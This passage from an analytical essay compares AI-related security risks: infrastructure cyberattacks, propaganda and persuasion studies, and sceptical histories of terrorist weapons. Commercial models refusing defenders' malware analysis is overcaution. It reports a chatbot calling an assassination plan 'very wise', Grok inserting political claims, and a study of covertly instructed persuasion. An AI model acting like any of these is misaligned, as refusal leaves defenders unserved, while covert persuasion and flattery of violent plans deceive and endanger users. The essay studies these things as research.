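Most experts attribute that attack to Russia. They attribute Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran, to the United States and Israel. Governments have the advantage in such attacks because they can pay specialists for years, gather intelligence on a particular plant and buy the same equipment to practise on. They can also enter a network and wait until a war makes the access useful. Terrorist groups rarely have that much patience or money, and they have simpler ways to cause a blackout. In the GAO's covert test, both plans for attacking the grid were physical.

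AI may narrow this gap. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report suggests that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, according to the news site CyberScoop. Its cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company disrupted the operations it describes.

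The claim is more convincing for office networks than for power stations. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version finished the range a month later, which suggests that general knowledge of control systems is becoming easier to obtain. A real attacker would still need to know how a specific plant works, and the range had no engineers who might notice a problem and switch to manual controls. Criminals and hostile states are therefore likely to gain from AI sooner than terrorists.

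### AI inside infrastructure

Infrastructure companies are also adopting AI in their own operations, which adds two kinds of risk that Homeland Security's guidelines recognise: attacks on the AI and failures that no attack caused.

Bengio and colleagues consider attacks on AI most serious where the system is used in sensitive work. If an attacker corrupts the AI that a water company uses to detect intruders, an intrusion could look normal. If staff had also stopped checking for themselves, the company would be worse off than with no AI.

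One concern is that many companies may rely on the same AI model and so fail together. If ten water companies each had separate monitoring software that failed independently one day in 100, all ten would almost never fail on the same day. If they all used one AI model that failed just as often, they would lose their monitoring together about three or four times a year. The average number of failures would be the same, but no company with working software would be left to send engineers to help the others. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

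The United States has struggled to establish how large these risks are. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the agencies responsible for each type of infrastructure to assess the risks from AI. In December 2024 GAO reviewed the 17 resulting assessments and found that none had measured both how likely a harmful event was and how much damage it would do. All described uses of AI, and 16 considered possible risks, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. But ten did not match any protective measures to specific risks, and the other seven did so only partly.

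The agencies had been given just 90 days, and Homeland Security's instructions, which the department agreed to improve, had left out some of what GAO was looking for. In 2025 the government paused the underlying infrastructure policy for a review, and as of February 2026 the department expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027. The agencies closest to the problem had not estimated its size, which weakens any claim that infrastructure should come first, though a low ranking would have no better basis.

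### Attack and defence

The strongest reason for optimism is that defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own systems. They can test software before releasing it, they have the source code and full access to their systems, and a single repair can protect every user who installs it. AISI ran a range of frontier models against a copy of its own research platform for two weeks and fixed several real weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that AI could also rewrite large amounts of old software to make it more secure. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one expert expected defenders to close flaws at a speed and scale that attackers could not match.

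Those who expect AI to help attackers more than defenders point out that a hacker needs only one way in. Hackers can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails, whereas a hospital has to be sure that an AI system will not shut down the wrong machine. The experts at the meeting also listed other obstacles for defenders, such as staff who already receive more security alerts than they can read, legal requirements and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems. Even if the software were perfect, attackers could still deceive employees, and AI makes it easier to impersonate a colleague or a supplier.

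Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial frontier models, the models refused to work on the malicious code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack, though attackers can use the same model just as freely.

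The balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on timing. Suppose attackers once needed 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company took 20 days to install the repair, so the company was safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the company's to ten, the company is exposed for eight days even though it installs the repair twice as fast. This is why the NCSC asks for updates within hours.

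Defenders may therefore have the advantage in the long run, as software improves, but still face a dangerous few years first. Big technology companies can probably shorten their repair times enough, but hospitals and small utilities, which have old equipment and few security staff, will find it much harder. Intrusions at these places are also the most likely to hurt someone.

### Whether cyberattacks kill

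People who put mass-casualty weapons or terrorism first object that cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine caused no known deaths, and the harm from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was financial. Amodei ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks for this reason.

The usual reply is that deaths from cyberattacks are harder to trace than deaths from a bomb. When a hospital loses its computers, some patients wait longer for treatment, and a few die who might have lived. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors in a patient's death.

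Using hospital records, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health care researchers at the University of Minnesota, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. They counted only patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, so the full toll was probably higher. The estimate is still far lower than the death toll from terrorism, and it covers a period when AI gave hackers little help.

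A long power cut could do much more damage. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of homes in Texas without electricity, many for days, and state health officials counted 246 deaths, mostly from the cold. The disaster gives a rough idea of what a successful attack on a power grid in winter might do, although the weather would have killed some of these people even with the power on.

The failures can also spread from power to water, phones and fuel, and engineers need phones to coordinate repairs. Emergency planners rely heavily on borrowing crews and equipment from unaffected places. With AI, a group that once had enough skilled people to attack one electricity company might attack ten at once, leaving none of them with crews to lend.

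Deaths on this scale fall well short of what Amodei fears. Righetti estimates that AI help for lone biological attackers adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. To match that, hackers using AI would have to cause nearly 50 disasters as deadly as the Texas storm every year. Supporters of the cyber-first view can answer that Righetti had to guess how many people would attempt a biological attack, while hospitals already deal with ransomware. They also doubt that deaths should be the only measure, since a country that cannot rely on its power, payments or hospitals is in serious trouble even if few people die.

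## The view that harm to social cohesion comes first

People who put harm to social cohesion first argue that AI already makes it easier to spread propaganda, win recruits and fake evidence, so the damage will build up even if no terrorist ever makes a CBRN weapon and no hacker blacks out a city. Cohesion usually weakens gradually, which makes the damage harder to see than that from an epidemic, a bombing or a blackout. Weaker cohesion could also make the other dangers worse, because people who distrust their government are less likely to follow its advice in an epidemic.

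Few analysts defend this ranking outright. Jonathan Hall, whose term as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation ended in November 2026, comes closest. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) listed seven ways AI could contribute to terrorism, including "social degradation", by which he meant disinformation that turns groups against each other or against the state. He thought AI might eventually have its greatest impact here, although terrorism law does not cover it.

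### How AI could weaken social cohesion

Terrorist groups once needed printing presses, translators and secret distribution networks. Daniel Byman, a terrorism researcher, and V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, argue in CSIS's July 2026 brief that AI removes much of this need. One person can now translate a text, design a poster and produce a video. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan reportedly began training its propagandists in AI in 2023, and it made deepfake news bulletins after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Using an artificial newsreader also avoids exposing a real presenter whom the police could identify and arrest.

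AI can also help propaganda stay online. Platforms keep digital fingerprints of known terrorist material and automatically block copies. Hall points out that a propagandist can use AI to translate the text or alter the pixels so the fingerprint no longer matches.

Recruiters can use the same tools to tailor their appeals. A group that once printed one leaflet for everybody can send a religious message to one teenager and a message about immigration to another. Advertisers and political campaigns have long done this, but it took staff and money. Some groups may avoid these tools. Hall notes that al-Qaeda values authentic messages from its leaders and might not want a machine to write them.

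Foreign governments can use AI to run large numbers of fake personas, each with a consistent personality and fluency in the local language. Byman and Subrahmanian expect that states such as Iran would rather give their allies this kind of help than support catastrophic attacks, because they can then deny involvement and avoid a war with a stronger country.

Fakes can do the most harm just after an attack, when few facts are known. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect. They did this without AI, but today someone could support such a rumour with a convincing fake video before the police could check it. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that a fake may confuse or anger viewers enough to start a riot, even if they don't fully believe it. As fakes become common, people may also dismiss real evidence. That could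 occasionally help, as Hall suggests that terrorist videos may have less effect if viewers suspect that a computer made them.

### Chatbots and radicalisation

Hall considers chatbots the hardest problem for terrorism law. His main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, a man with poor mental health who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told a chatbot called Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise". In October 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years for treason.

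People usually become extremists partly through other people, such as friends, relatives or a recruiter. A chatbot could fill that role for someone who has nobody else to talk to. It is always available and tends to agree with the user, and no third person is there to object. Hall calls this a "closed loop". Byman and Subrahmanian add that many people already use chatbots for companionship, and that developers of small open models have had little reason to add safeguards.

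British law is hard to apply to such conversations. Encouraging someone to commit terrorism can be a crime, but a chatbot is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence or be its victim. Its developer usually cannot predict what it will write. In 2024 Hall called for new laws against chatbots that could radicalise users, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He was more cautious in his 2025 report. He knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people, and Sarai was a virtual girlfriend. If Parliament wanted a new offence, he preferred one aimed at people who make programs specifically designed to stir up hatred.

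Chail's case was also the only one Hall knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack with the attacker. Later cases, such as the shootings in Canada and Florida, mostly concern help with planning. Even in Chail's case, it is hard to tell whether Sarai strengthened his intention or only agreed with it. Byman and Subrahmanian stress that most lonely people never become terrorists, so the danger is probably limited to the few users who are already close to violence.

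### Why the effect may build up slowly

Byman and Subrahmanian base their forecast on how terrorists have used earlier technologies. A failed experiment can expose a group to the police or waste money it cannot replace, so most groups stick to guns and bombs. They adopt new technology once it is cheap and widespread. The Islamic State used social media and encrypted messaging that others had invented, and for a time it used social media better than most governments. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to follow this pattern, with many small improvements in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and planning.

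They also give reasons to expect each improvement to be small. Most propaganda fails, and many people who see extremist material reject it. Extremists compete for attention with everyone else online, and their brutality often puts people off. The platforms have far more staff and expertise than any terrorist group. Meta says nearly 40,000 people work on its safety and security.

Broekaret and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of AI for the Hudson Institute, similarly found that AI makes the worst possible attacks more severe but only moderately worsens likelier dangers such as propaganda, though small gains can compound. This suggests that harm to social cohesion is more likely but smaller, so putting it first requires believing that a great many small effects do more damage in total than a rare catastrophe.

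### AI against expert persuaders

Experiments can at least measure how well AI changes minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in about 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, among them four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

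| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it gave. AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving them false information. A propagandist who does not care about accuracy therefore loses very little persuasive power, which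 is worrying for trust in what is real.

AI also changed what people did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the charity's former canvassing firm raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation decision.

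### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments were paid to listen to an argument. In ordinary life they ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to insert its message into unrelated conversations. The chatbot Grok did this very obviously in May 2025, when it added claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about topics such as baseball.

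Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

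| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical amount of text about the policy, per relevant conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but the broader measure of opinion in the first row showed a slight effect.

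The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a long conversation with a persuasive AI model. Velez and colleagues measured how much a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for something else. The single open conversation in the Velez study, which resembled the earlier experiments, was also very persuasive.

Only about half of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the whole effect came from them, it was about 0.068 standard deviations per person reached, twice the group's average but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reaching only half the group therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap. A brief aside also persuades less than an open conversation, which, probably along with some fading of the effect, explains the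 remaining factor of five.

The researchers had tried hard to make the subject come up. They chose an economic policy because people often ask about money and work, and when only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks, they added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never saw the policy mentioned. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

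A small effect could still matter in an election. If 3 million of a country's 10 million voters use the same chatbot, and its owner moves 1% of them from one side to the other, the margin changes by 60,000 votes, which could decide a close race. Velez and colleagues tested a subject on which few people had firm views, and they expect less movement on divisive issues. But they did not try training a model to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do.

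Neither experiment tested radicalisation. Shifting someone's views on economic policy by a few points is different from persuading them to kill, and the people most at risk may respond differently from paid volunteers. Persuasive AI can also work against extremism. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

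### Russian and Iranian campaigns

A foreign government has a harder task than the owner of a popular chatbot, because it has to find an audience first. The Record reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns that had tried to do this with ChatGPT's help. Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also forged documents and presented them as leaks. Some of the resulting claims attracted enough attention that officials had to deny them.

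The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, including reprints, in around a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but few people seem to have noticed them. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

The parts that reached people relied on old methods, such as a front organisation and editors who accepted articles from strangers. AI made the articles easier to write, but writing was not the main obstacle. This fits Velez and colleagues' finding that it is hard to get a message to people at all. However, OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and a count of articles does not measure how many readers changed their minds.

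### Fear of AI as a motive for violence

AI can also divide a society without being used for propaganda, because the technology itself angers or frightens some people. In April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, a Texas man allegedly attacked the home of an AI company's chief executive with a petrol bomb. Prosecutors say he carried a document advocating violence against AI executives and investors. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* identifies the target as the head of OpenAI and says the suspect allegedly went on to the company's headquarters with incendiary materials.

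In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). An arson attack intended to force a government to stop AI development could meet the British legal definition of terrorism.

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), Riley McCabe of CSIS examines whether concerns about AI could become a lasting terrorist cause, comparing the record of anti-AI violence with the way earlier causes emerged. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that researchers have focused too much on how terrorists use AI and too little on the grievances it creates. He thinks AI is producing conditions that have led to political violence before, partly by changing the labour market. His precedents range from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early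 nineteenth century, to attacks by animal-rights extremists.

So far there is no sign of a single organised movement, and the Counter Extremism Project and HSToday both caution against inferring one from the April attacks. People oppose AI for very different reasons, including lost jobs, local data centres and fear of human extinction, and may agree on little else. But lone attackers who share a cause and imitate each other do not need an organisation. Companies may also be making the problem worse by presenting AI as unstoppable. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reported that such talk can make people desperate.

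### Why this harm is the hardest to measure

Lost trust is harder to measure than deaths from a bombing or the cost of a cyberattack, because there is no agreed unit for it. Surveys can track whether people trust their government, but scandals, prices and wars also affect the answers. Hall traces the 2021 attack on the US Capitol partly to online conspiracy theories, which flourished before chatbots were common. If something similar happened now, it would be very hard to work out how much AI had contributed.

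Detecting small effects also requires very large studies. Velez and colleagues analysed answers from 2,566 people, and their estimate of the shift in the hypothetical vote ranged from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right one. A similar experiment would need around 37,000 people to reliably detect a true shift of 1 point. Velez and colleagues could at least decide who received the covert messages, whereas a government studying a real foreign campaign has no comparable group that it can be sure was not exposed.

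Propaganda can sometimes be linked directly to an attack. The man who attacked a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022 credited Terrorgram, an online network of far-right extremists, in his manifesto. Britain banned the network in 2024, partly for that reason, according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026). Such links are useful evidence, but only of the small part of the harm that ends in violence.

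### Whether opinion is a security matter

Critics object that a government that treats social cohesion as a security matter may start treating unpopular opinions as threats. Hall cites Turkey, where the authorities treated anyone who had used a particular encrypted messaging app as a member of a banned organisation. He warns that even in Britain, exceptional powers that Parliament creates to fight terrorism can spread to ordinary crime.

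Speech is also only indirectly connected to the violence it may inspire. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs. Hall uses this case to argue that broadcasters should not have to censor themselves just because one viewer might commit a crime. The same reasoning applies to most of what people write with AI.

Monitoring opinion is a poor way to find dangerous people. Suppose 100 million adults in a country worry about AI, and 100 of them would turn violent. A system that wrongly flags only 1% of the peaceful ones would flag about a million innocent people. Krištopaitytė (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was preparing to watch its critics. AI companies have real attacks to worry about, but researchers warn that mass surveillance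 of peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence, according to AlterNet.

Defenders of the category answer that governments can act against deception and leave opinions alone. Britain's foreign interference offence, created in 2023, can cover disinformation, but only when someone spreads it on behalf of a foreign power or for its benefit, so a citizen who sincerely holds the same view commits no crime. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers had become more political, which would not involve monitoring citizens.

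These limits answer much of the objection, but they also narrow the category. Most of the distrust that worries Hall could come from citizens repeating false stories they believe, which the security services in a free country can do little about. Teachers, journalists and politicians may be able to do more. So even if AI does its greatest damage to social cohesion, that damage could still be a poor candidate for the largest share of a security budget.

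## The view that the terrorism danger is overstated

Some terrorism researchers think that fear of what terrorists might do with AI goes beyond the evidence. They accept that terrorists use AI, but they doubt it will make terrorism much deadlier, and they worry about how governments might respond. Their main precedent is the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American and British leaders feared that terrorists would soon obtain weapons of mass destruction (broadly, CBRN weapons). That fear helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, and terrorists have managed only crude ones since.

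### From al-Qaeda to the Islamic State

Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the research organisation New America, reviewed this history in the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, the US military academy, and found that the fear had some basis. Before the 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sketched a bomb for him. Bin Laden claimed to have nuclear material already, but Bergen thinks al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. American forces in Afghanistan later found laboratories and plans for making nerve agents. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that these finds showed al-Qaeda's interest was real.

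Al-Qaeda's interest never led to an effective weapon. In 2006 and 2007 its branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions were killing people but the chlorine was not. The branch later became the Islamic State, which had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. Bergen also describes plots to use the poison ricin in Britain, Germany and India, the latest in 2025. None led to an attack.

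### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money and scientific training than almost any other terrorist group. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

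Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and other sites, but nobody fell ill and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, yet showed no sign of poisoning. The anthrax work had little effect beyond a terrible smell. Neighbours complained and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

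The most likely explanation, according to Bleek, is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage, because its production was crude and its spraying equipment worked badly. The head of the programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and that police activity led the cult to shelve the work several times. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

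The cult did better with chemical weapons, which suited its members' training. Its sarin attack on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and the Tokyo attack killed 13 and injured more than 5,800, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. A 14th victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020, ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports, bringing the total for the two attacks to 22. Sceptics consider this a small number for a group with scientists, factories and hundreds of millions of dollars. The thousands of injuries are a reason not to judge such attacks by deaths alone.

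### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, so the case never went to trial. A scientific committee reported in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that laboratory evidence could not settle where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not only the science.

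The deaths were limited because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, letters reach fewer people than a release into the air would, and doctors could give antibiotics to those who might have been exposed.

Bergen compares the letters with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Florida, in which one man with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people.

| Attacker | Resources | Weapon | Deaths from the weapon |
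|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1993 | Scientists and a large budget | Botulinum toxin and anthrax | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995 | The same | Sarin | 22 |
| Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI, 2001 | Expertise and a government laboratory | Anthrax | 5 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–2007 | Insurgent network | Chlorine | None, according to the CIA officer |
| Pulse gunman, 2016 | Guns available in shops | Semi-automatic weapons | 49 |

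Comparing Ivins with the gunman assumes that both wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the anthrax letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender did not have that aim, so the death toll is a poor guide to what an expert could do. The case is better evidence for the sceptics' point about skill, because the attacker, if the FBI is right, was a leading specialist with access to a secure laboratory.

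### Why terrorists prefer familiar weapons

Martha Crenshaw, who has studied terrorism for decades, is still puzzled by when and why terrorists change their methods. She told Moghadam and Rassler (2026), in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, that technology may determine tactics, in which case terrorists will inevitably use drones, AI or weapons of mass destruction once these are available.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, reject this in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel. They start from the idea of an "affordance", something an object or place allows someone to do. A tree can provide food, a lookout or an escape from a predator, depending on who is using it. Terrorists likewise look for violent uses in ordinary things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found such a use for a cheap pocket timer that reminded motorists when their parking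 would expire. An affordance can also be false. A chatbot's instructions, for example, may look useful but be wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell.

Other researchers had already listed the features that attract terrorists to a technology, such as being cheap, simple, reliable and easy to hide. Glazzard and colleagues reduced 19 of these features to three questions:

- **Capability.** AI speeds up propaganda and research, but they found little evidence of a route from a chatbot's answer to a new kind of attack.
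- **Availability.** AI does well here, since chatbots are cheap and easy to use. Access is still uneven: only 13% of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, were online in 2025.
- **Effect.** More propaganda may not produce more terrorists.

They acknowledge that nobody has tested the original lists against evidence. The lists also describe what terrorists have preferred in the past, so they work best for predicting similar choices.

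Secrecy also makes it harder for terrorists to experiment. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe a dilemma that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro identified. Terrorists have to communicate to plan an attack, but each message gives the police another chance to find them. Hiding also takes time away from planning. A complicated weapon makes the dilemma worse because it requires more people, purchases and tests than a knife attack does.

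Glazzard and colleagues think terrorists are quick to adopt communications technology, having taken up newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first. Their weapons have changed much less. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses to scout the area beforehand, but he carried out the attack with a truck.

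### The "pandemonium" narrative

Broekaert and Clarke think a popular account of terrorism and technology is wrong about how terrorists learn. In this account, which they call the narrative of pandemonium, terrorists adopt every invention quickly and skilfully while slow governments struggle to catch up, often with catastrophic results. Broekaert and Clarke are just as critical of people who expect AI to do only good.

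In their account, a group begins with clumsy experiments. It then improves its methods through practice, while companies improve the technology. If this works, effective use rises sharply until governments and companies find ways to respond, and then each side has to keep adapting to the other. Groups can also lose what they have learned. The Islamic State became very good at building car bombs, but the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers had died.

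Much of what Broekaert and Clarke found about terrorists' use of AI looks like an early, clumsy stage of adoption. In June 2025, a magazine published by the Islamic State's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the claim. Its suggested uses included coming up with ideas for a business selling modest clothing. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser who had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot. Analysts have predicted for years that terrorists would use self-driving cars to deliver bombs, but this has not happened.

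The weakness of this account is that it has no timetable for when terrorist groups might get better at using AI. A group that uses AI badly today could continue to do so or could be a year from a breakthrough. Broekaert and Clarke also warn that the public learns about only some plots, so the number of known cases is probably lower than the actual number.

### Official warnings and surveillance

Critical terrorism scholars study how governments and international bodies describe terrorism and what those descriptions allow them to do. In *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, Martini (2026) applied this approach to two 2021 UN reports, *Algorithms and Terrorism* and a companion report on using AI to counter terrorism online in South and South-East Asia.

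Martini argues that UNICRI and UNCCT treated a lack of evidence as a reason for more concern. They found no concrete evidence that terrorists intended to use AI, but thought it "prudent to assume" that terrorists knew about it. They also asked experts to score the likelihood of fictional attacks, which in Martini's view made speculation look like measurement. The companion report presented AI as part of the solution, discussing software to predict attacks, find signs of radicalisation and remove extremist material. It called prediction a "Holy Grail" for security forces. UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledged the dangers to privacy and other rights, but Martini objects that they treated these mostly as technical problems, which left little room to ask whether governments should use such systems at all.

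Martini's criticism of the scores is convincing, since a number from 0 to 5 is only as reliable as the guess behind it. The link to surveillance is less certain, because she studied the wording of two reports and does not claim that governments have made this vision established practice. The UN's assumption came before the evidence but turned out to be right, as Boko Haram was using AI by 2023, though that does not justify every measure proposed in response.

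Glazzard and colleagues worry about an "availability cascade", in which people find a danger more believable because they keep hearing about it, and then talk about it more. Their example is cyberterrorism. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 researchers still could not confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. For a government ranking the risks, the most practical part of the sceptics' case is that money and attention given to such fears are not available for other threats. Glazzard and colleagues think AI-assisted cyberattacks by hostile states and criminals may be much more serious than AI-assisted terrorism.

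They cite Iraq to show how much harm a mistaken fear can do. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Bergen. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was only one reason for the war. But even if it accounted for a tenth of the civilian deaths, that would be 20,000 people, compared with 27 killed by Aum's sarin and the anthrax letters together. The comparison is a strong argument against drastic action on weak evidence, but a weaker one against minor precautions, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain questions.

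### Replies to the sceptics

The most direct reply is that terrorists failed because they lacked skill, and AI may provide it. Bleek thinks Aum's own bungling contributed as much to its failures as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be more competent. The cult also kept trying after every failure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research on Aum, compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, according to CNAS. Most of them have bizarre ideas that come to nothing, but eventually one of the chambers "turns out to be loaded".

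How much AI adds to the danger depends on how many obstacles it helps a group overcome. Suppose a group faces four obstacles and has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each. Its overall chance of success is one in 10,000. If AI removes one obstacle, the overall chance rises only to one in 1,000. If AI raises the chance at every obstacle to one in two, the overall chance rises to one in 16. Even if sceptics are right that better information alone would not have saved Aum's weapons programme, they could be wrong about an AI system that helps at every stage.

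The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Righetti estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without AI help and 1% with it. The chance of 25 years without such an epidemic is about 96% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher one, so that record is too short to distinguish between them. It is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, at which the chance would be about 7%. In most of those years, AI could also give little help.

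Bergen himself doubts that the pattern will last. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. They were harmless to people and might help treat bacterial infections, but Bergen thinks the same methods could offer a new way to make biological weapons. He also points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and engineering was the most popular subject. He acknowledges that creating new viruses is still very complex and requires special laboratories.

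Bergen finds the current warnings more credible than those of 2001 because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This reason is weak, since those leaders have less experience of terrorists and, like Amodei, a commercial interest in the subject. His better argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The attacks of 11 September were unfamiliar in this way.

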